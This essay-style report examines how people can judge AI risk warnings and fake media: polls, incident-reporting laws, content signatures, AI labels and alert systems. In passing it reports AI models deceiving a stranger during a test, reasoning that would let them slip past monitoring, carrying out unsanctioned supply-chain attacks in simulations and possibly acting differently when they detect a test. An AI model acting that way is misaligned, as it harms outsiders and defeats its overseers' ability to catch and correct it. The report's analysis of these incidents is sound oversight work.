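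Suspicion about motives is a good reason to give a warning less weight, and Bayes' rule shows how much less. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is serious. If a company would warn about it 80 percent of the time when it is serious and 40 percent of the time when it isn't, because warnings are good publicity, the warning should raise her estimate to 33 percent. If the company would warn only 8 percent of the time when the danger isn't serious, her estimate should rise to 71 percent. A self-interested warning is still some evidence as long as the company is more likely to give it when the danger is real.

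Independent tests can replace some of this guesswork. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected partners, saying it was too good at hacking for a wider release. AISI then tested the model. HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype* says the results give some independent support to the company's claims, although on some tests the model did not differ much from other recent ones. A reader could accept these findings without deciding whether Anthropic had been sincere.

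### A resignation without an incident

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly in the race to build self-improving superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

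Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Coxon was not reporting a secret incident, so there was no transcript to authenticate. The marketing explanation is weak because he gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry, though a resignation can still bring someone attention. A sincere forecast can still be wrong, and Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that no log or laboratory result could confirm today.

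Public attention to AI risk surged after the resignation. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reports that Coxon's post got 104 million views and that The Wall Street Journal covered it within hours. Views don't show how many people read or believed the post. Still, a few paragraphs by a named person willing to quit seem to have drawn at least as much attention as the institute's well-documented account of an actual attack. If so, public attention may depend less on thorough documentation than on who is speaking and how easy the message is to understand.

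### Belief, distrust and support for action

Polls suggest that many Americans believe warnings about AI but distrust the companies that give them. The table combines three surveys, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain), *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which covers an AP-NORC poll.

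| Source and month of publication or fieldwork | Belief or worry | Priority or support for action |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct | 6% ranked AI among their top two issues |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development |
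| Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026 | 64% thought AI was developing too fast | About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since 73 percent were concerned about human survival, at least 47 percent must have been both distrustful and concerned. Evidently, people can distrust a messenger without dismissing the danger. Some may distrust the companies because they believe the danger is real and see the companies continuing to develop AI anyway.

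Support for safety standards was higher than concern about survival, so at least 13 percent of people supported the standards without saying they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. That fits the cost-loss rule, since requiring standards seems like a small burden to most poll respondents, though it may not seem so to a company. Fewer people supported stronger action. When asked about the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

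In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction was likely, but only about 2 percent of voters both thought so and put AI among their top two issues. Some of the rest may feel helpless, and others may care about AI but care more about rent and health care this year.

These surveys can't show how much the July test or Coxon's resignation changed opinion, because their questions and respondents differed. The clearest comparison over time comes from Quinnipiac, which asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, little changed since March. The question wasn't about extinction, so concern about catastrophe could still have grown. In Britain, however, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found rising worry.

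All of this evidence is about what people believe and say they support. Telling an interviewer that the government should act is much easier than voting for a candidate because of their position on AI.

### Runaway medical robots

Five days after Coxon's announcement, an X account posted a video of a white humanoid robot in a blue hospital gown running from the police through a city. The caption said cameras had caught it live and it was neither staged nor a demonstration. Lead Stories' *Videos Of Medical Robots Run Away From Reality* (2026) traces it to a trend for AI-generated videos of this kind, many with captions like those on television news. In one, a robot knocks over a popcorn cart, scores a soccer goal and celebrates. The fact-checkers found errors typical of AI-generated video, such as a shop called "Policeice".

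People who believe the videos are real probably lose little, since the videos don't call for evacuation or any other action. Many viewers may have enjoyed them as jokes, and some posts had hashtags identifying them as AI-generated. Lead Stories did not measure how many people believed the videos or whether the videos changed anyone's view of AI risk.

They could still give people the wrong idea of what to look for. The incidents at AISI and Anthropic involved software agents writing text and code, which nobody in the street would have noticed. Someone who expects a dangerous AI system to look like an escaped robot may find a real incident report dull, much as fake tsunami videos might make a real wave seem small. And if a hospital robot did injure someone, the first genuine video would look like another fake.

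### Reports that don't need public belief

The public may not need to be able to check a transcript if someone with access can check it and has the power to act. Several American states have started to create channels for this, and AISI already tests models with developers' cooperation.

| Channel | Timing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
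| Incident reports to New York | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Independent audits under an Illinois law | Every year | Law takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Testing by AISI | Before or after a model's release | Already happening, with developers' cooperation |

California's SB 53, a state law, lets officials keep incident reports out of public records, so a developer can describe an incident without publishing a dangerous method or having to persuade anyone on social media. But the public must trust officials to respond properly to reports it can't see.

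The law also defines a critical safety incident more narrowly than many people might expect. The definition mainly covers death, injury or catastrophic harm, along with certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer to evade control. The July test probably falls outside it, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger rather than Anthropic. A state with a working reporting system might therefore never receive a report of the year's best-known AI incident.

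Deadlines don't help until someone notices the incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's written reasoning made its actions sound acceptable. Even after discovery, the deadlines are better suited to learning from an incident than to stopping it. If they had run from July 28, New York's would have fallen on July 31 and California's on August 12, while the institute had stopped its tests within an hour.

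Audits could find incidents that developers miss or prefer not to report. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require annual audits of large developers of advanced AI. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. That commitment is voluntary, and auditors may not want to upset a company that chooses and pays them.

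Evaluators with access to a model can find problems before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes pre-release tests in which the OpenAI model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But even with access, the evaluators could not fully settle whether the model would do the same outside a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89 percent of runs GPT-6 Astra wrote, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might behave differently with real ones.

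Outsiders without access to AI systems depend on the press. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards based on news articles. Its entry *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) has an AI-generated summary. Such a monitor makes reports easier to find, but it can't establish what happened if journalists misunderstood the event.

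### If a severe incident happened

The incidents so far have caused limited harm, so we can only infer how people would respond to a severe one. The polls suggest that the public would not dismiss the warning just because it involved AI, but their questions were about danger in general, and someone who worries about AI may still reject a particular transcript.

Disagreement about what an incident means seems more likely to delay a response than doubt that it happened. Three months after the July test, the people who knew most about it still disagreed about the newer models, even though they had full transcripts and faced no emergency. In a severe incident, officials might have an hour to decide whether to shut down a system that hospitals and banks rely on. If they weighed the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of waiting, they would probably take minor steps quickly, such as stopping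 a test or cutting one system off from the internet, and wait for better evidence before taking more disruptive ones. No AI incident has yet tested these predictions.

Denial might be easier for an AI developer that wanted to hide an incident than for a politician caught on video. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, calling evidence fake worked against written reports of a scandal but mostly failed against video, and evidence about AI systems is mostly text. If an employee leaked a genuine transcript, the company could call it AI-generated, and perhaps nobody outside the company would have the original to check it against. The comparison with politicians is only an analogy, and it would be weaker if the incident were an attack and the target had its own logs.

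The same weakness would help someone fake an incident. A forged transcript of a popular model helping to plan an attack could spread before the developer had finished searching its records, and many people would have little reason to trust the developer's denial. Officials or evaluators who already had access could check the company's logs, possibly within hours. Current reporting laws don't clearly provide for such checks, because they mainly require developers to report real incidents, not to disprove fabricated ones.

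## Ways to make a real warning checkable

Officials with access to an AI company's logs could use them to expose a forged transcript within hours, but a resident watching a video of a burning refinery has no such records. Engineers, regulators and emergency managers have proposed several ways to help her. Some would give her better evidence about the video, while others would let her act sensibly before anyone knows whether the video is real.

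The most important test of each measure is whether it helps people tell real warnings from false ones or only changes how readily they respond. A measure that only makes people more suspicious will lead some of them to ignore a real fire.

### What a signature on a file proves

Cameras, phones and editing programs can attach a signed record of a file's history to the file. Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), sets out how to do this. A refinery worker who films a leak on a phone that supports the standard could share the video with such a record attached.

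The phone first records statements about the video, called *assertions*, such as the time and the type of device. One assertion contains a *hash*, a short string of characters that would be different if even one pixel changed. The phone then lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest* in *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification. If a newsroom later trims the video, its editing program can add a second manifest that records the change.

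A viewer's app checks the signature with a matching public key and computes the hash again. If somebody has altered the video since the last signature, the hashes won't match. According to an explainer from C2PA, each app also has a list of the certification authorities it accepts, which verify signers' identities before issuing them certificates. C2PA (2025) describes a similar list of services that certify the time of a signature, so that viewers can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

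A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular key vouched for this exact file by a particular time, but not that the leak happened. The worker could have filmed a screen playing a fake video, and the signature would still be valid. Somebody could also stage a leak, or post a genuine video with a false caption. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a valid manifest can support a chain of custody without establishing that the event occurred.

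Signing systems can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken.

### When most genuine files have signatures

Signatures should help people tell real files from fakes when the files are signed. A forger can't add the fire department's signature to a fake without the department's key, so residents can trust the department's signed videos more without also trusting other people's videos more. But many genuine videos will have no signature. The witness may have an old phone or may worry that the record will identify her. Wu and colleagues note that a manifest can also disappear when a platform re-encodes a file or somebody takes a screenshot.

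This could hurt a bystander with a genuine but unsigned video, because unsigned recordings look more suspicious as more genuine ones carry signatures. In the earlier deniability example, with 30 percent of recordings fake, an unsigned recording had a 31 percent chance of being fake once 80 percent of genuine recordings were signed. If 98 percent were signed, the chance would be 82 percent, because few genuine recordings would remain in the unsigned group.

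If 80 percent of genuine recordings started with signatures but platforms stripped half of those signatures, an unsigned recording would have only a 13 percent chance of being fake. A viewer who knew how many genuine recordings started with signatures, but not that platforms removed some, would estimate 31 percent. Telling people to look for signatures before platforms reliably preserve them could make people too suspicious of genuine recordings.

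A newsroom could check a bystander's video and sign its own copy. Viewers would then be relying on the newsroom's judgment, which helps only if they trust the newsroom and it finishes checking in time.

### Labels on AI-generated images

Labels mark synthetic images instead of genuine ones. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested them with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. Some posts had a label that explained how the image was made (*process-based*), warned that it might mislead people (*harm-based*), or did both.

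All the labels lowered belief in the post's claims. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post, so someone might believe a fake flood video less and still share it.

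Every image in these experiments was misleading, so they can't show whether labels help people tell misleading images from genuine ones. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan also included genuine images in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real photos and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. They asked whether the event in each post had taken place, which matters more for a warning than whether AI made the picture. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images had a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

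| Image | Change in belief that the event took place (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| AI image with a label | −0.09 |
| AI image without a label | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Real photo, never labeled | +0.02 |

The two labels had almost identical effects. Belief in the labeled AI images fell while belief in the real photos rose, which a general increase in suspicion could not have produced. The labels therefore seem to have helped people tell real photos from AI images, although the researchers always labeled the right images, and a platform's software won't always do so.

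Labels also made people slightly more willing to believe unlabeled images. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this the *implied authenticity effect*, since people may take a missing label as a sign that an image is real. The increase was statistically significant for real photos but not for AI images, though the study was too small to show whether the two increases differ.

Assuming the average effects stayed the same, labels would raise overall belief in AI images only if platforms labeled fewer than about 11 percent of them, or fewer than 17 percent if unlabeled AI images gain as much belief as unlabeled images did on average. That is reassuring, but the fakes that escape labels probably include those whose makers worked hardest to hide their origin.

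Pawelczyk and colleagues also discuss a 2020 study in which Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with fact-checks on headlines. The effect disappeared when Pennycook's team also added "Verified" labels. Signatures on genuine files might work the same way for images, but a bystander's video would have neither a signature nor a "Verified" label.

An AI label doesn't settle whether a warning is true, either. Altay and Gilardi (2024), whose work Pawelczyk and colleagues cite, found that people believed headlines less when they were labeled as AI-written, even if the headlines were accurate. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, China, that carried an AI label. The authorities still detained the person who published it, because the emergency was false.

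### European law and platform practice

The main labeling duties in the European Union's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that providers of AI systems must add machine-readable marks to the content their systems generate. Deployers, the organizations that use those systems, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

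The European Union gave providers with systems already on the market another four months to add the marks, and that period ended on December 2. The law firm Reed Smith notes that nobody has to label deepfakes from before August 2, so these can keep circulating unlabeled.

The EU AI Act's definition of a deepfake, as the European Commission summarizes it, includes realistic images of existing places and events as well as people. A company that published a deepfake video of a flood in a real town would have to disclose that it was made with AI. But the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional purposes, and someone forging an evacuation order has no reason to obey the rule. Software that automatically adds machine-readable marks to its output could help catch some of these people, though a determined forger could use a model without marks or try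 to remove them.

Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. As of November 18, the code had 266 signatories, 103 of them for the section on marking, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic (European Commission, 2026). The list did not include xAI, Midjourney or ByteDance, which make image generators. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and demonstrate compliance in another way.

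Several platforms and AI companies have adopted labels or marks for AI-generated content. Meta announced its approach to labeling in February 2024 and recently released a trial tool for recognizing images from Meta AI, according to Reinisch (2026) in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. In May 2026 YouTube began automatically labeling videos it detects as synthetic if the uploader has not disclosed this, according to Wu and colleagues. Google is working with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others on its SynthID watermark, a signal hidden in the content itself, Massin (2026) reports in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*.

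Much of this information comes from the companies and describes what they have launched, not what share of AI images gets a label. Viewers need to know that share to judge how far they can rely on a missing label as a sign that an image isn't AI-generated. Beaty wrote in September 2025 that social media platforms had barely adopted Content Credentials, though that may have changed since.

A viewer learns much more from finding a watermark than from not finding one. Wu and colleagues report that Google's detector helped debunk a hoax photo of a hospitalized senator in July 2026. If the detector had found nothing, the photo could have been genuine or made by a generator that doesn't use the watermark.

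### Official alerts that people can recognize

A resident who can check for an official alert doesn't have to judge whether a video is real. If the county sends every evacuation order to phones through a system that outsiders can't use, she has good reason to doubt an order that appears only on Facebook. A secure channel should raise discernment, because a forger can copy the county's wording but can't send the message through its system.

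Beaty recommends that authorities sign their messages and announce the end of a danger as deliberately as its beginning. A recognizable all-clear could have helped during the 2025 tsunami alert, when a chatbot wrongly told people that the warnings were over. Beaty reports no trial results for either proposal, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning.

The channel may also be less secure than people think. In 2019, Gyuhong Lee and colleagues showed that commercially available radio equipment could send false presidential alerts to American phones, which did not check the sender. They estimated that four small transmitters could reach almost everyone in a 50,000-seat stadium. In 2023, according to Beaty, hackers broadcast a fake announcement of martial law by Vladimir Putin in Russian border regions. The more people rely on one official channel, the more damage a successful fake will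 do.

Even an authentic alert can be wrong, as Hawaii's missile warning was. Authentication also doesn't help when people distrust the sender. In Congo, for example, a secure message about Ebola would have proved only that it came from response teams many people mistrusted. Beaty adds that government channels have posted AI misinformation, sometimes deliberately, which gives people a reason to doubt the next genuine alert. A local nurse or officer whom people know might persuade them more than better authentication would.

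### Finding a second source

Residents can also look for confirmation from someone who had no part in the first report. In the earlier dam example, a second independent clip raised the chance of a real failure from 15 to 77 percent. Independent confirmation improves discernment because real disasters usually produce several independent reports, while most hoaxes don't. It has worked for American officers, who compared a false missile warning with their satellites and radars, and for Reuters, which matched Netanyahu's video to a café's own pictures.

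Wu and colleagues advise people to contact the emergency authorities or a local source before acting on a crisis image. The main danger is that two sources may only look independent. Wu and colleagues describe a fraud against the Italian wealth manager Fideuram in which criminals used both cloned voices of executives and fake message threads. An employee who compared the calls with the messages would have found that they agreed, because the same people had produced both.

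Even a map can mislead someone who uses it to check a photo. In July 2026, Google added an AI image tool to Google Earth and withdrew it within a day, after users found that it could produce misleading reconstructions. Someone could have shared one as a genuine view of a disaster.

A resident should therefore choose a source that the person behind the first report is unlikely to control. She could call a number she already has, ask a friend who lives by the refinery, or look at a public river gauge. These checks take time, and in a fast emergency the friend may not answer before she has to leave.

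### Describing typical fakes in advance

Authorities could describe common fakes before people see them. Beaty suggests that emergency managers do this before each hurricane, wildfire or flu season, using examples such as exaggerated damage footage and forged official warnings. Ukraine warned soldiers and the public about a fake surrender video two weeks before one appeared, but the fake was so poorly made that it is impossible to tell how much the warning helped.

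Literacy lessons and general warnings have sometimes lowered belief in true news too, so it matters how researchers measure success. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed studies of online games in which players learn how misinformation works by pretending to spread it. After playing, people were more likely to call news false but no better at telling false news from true.

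A more specific warning about fakes might work better if it describes something that fakes have and genuine warnings lack. For example, "The county never cancels an evacuation order by social media post" gives residents a rule they can apply without becoming suspicious of the order itself, while "Many disaster videos are fake" may lead them to doubt genuine information too.

Advice about spotting fakes can fail because a real event may look like a fake one. Telling people that videos of giant waves are usually AI-generated would be accurate in most years but dangerous on the day of a giant tsunami. Forgers can also read the advice and change their methods.

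### Preparing while someone checks

People can start with small precautions before anyone knows whether a video is real. Under the cost-loss rule, these are often worthwhile even when the warning is probably false, and they can make waiting for confirmation less dangerous.

Suppose a video shows a dam failing and, if it is real, floodwater will reach a family's house in an hour. The county needs 40 minutes to confirm the video. The family needs 20 minutes to pack the car and 10 to drive to high ground. If they wait for confirmation before packing, they will reach safety after 70 minutes, which is too late. If they pack while the county checks and leave once it confirms the video, they will get there after 50. They don't have to believe the video to start packing, and if it turns out to be fake, they only have to unpack.

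This doesn't make people better at telling true warnings from false ones. The family needs less evidence to pack than to leave, so being slow to believe a true warning harms them less. Organizations have also taken precautions before they were certain. American bomber crews started their engines in June 1980, and the UK AI Security Institute stopped its tests in July 2026. These cases don't show how much harm the precautions prevented.

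Beaty proposes that platforms adopt a "crisis mode" in which they slow the spread of posts about a hazard in the affected area, put official alerts at the top of searches, and make users click through a notice before reposting unverified content. Platforms could do this without deciding which videos are real. But it would also slow a genuine video from the first witness, who might know about the hazard before the authorities do.

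Even small precautions become a burden if people have to take them often. In the dam example, once fakes became common, a family that packed the car after every clip would do so needlessly about five times out of six, and might stop before the real flood. Visible precautions carry a different risk, because neighbors may take a packed car as evidence that the danger is real.

### Deciding in advance what will trigger action

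A town can avoid arguing about evidence during a storm by agreeing beforehand on what will make it act. For example, it might decide in spring to close the school and start evacuation buses when the river gauge reaches four meters. Neither a fake video nor a false claim that a real video is fake would then change the decision. Residents also know that their neighbors have heard the same rule, so they have more reason to expect them to act.

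A trigger sets in advance the gauge reading at which a town will respond. It helps the town tell real warnings from false alarms only if the gauge is better evidence than whatever the town would otherwise have used.

Some evidence from floods suggests that acting on a trigger can help. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh after river forecasts passed a level agreed beforehand. Ashley Pople and colleagues later compared these households with similar ones that the program had been unable to pay. Households that got the money were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The researchers did not randomly choose who got paid, so other differences may explain part of the gap. They also studied the benefit of early money, without comparing a trigger with officials who decide on the day.

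A gauge can break, and an attacker who knows the rule can tamper with it. The town can guard against both by requiring confirmation from a second gauge or an observer on the riverbank before it takes its most disruptive steps. A bad threshold is harder to fix, because nobody may notice it until the flood comes. Officials who want to avoid action can also set the threshold too high, much as Wuhan's strict rules for confirming cases kept the early count of infections low. A chemical leak would need a separate rule, with sensors near the refinery and an agreement about who has to leave when they detect something.
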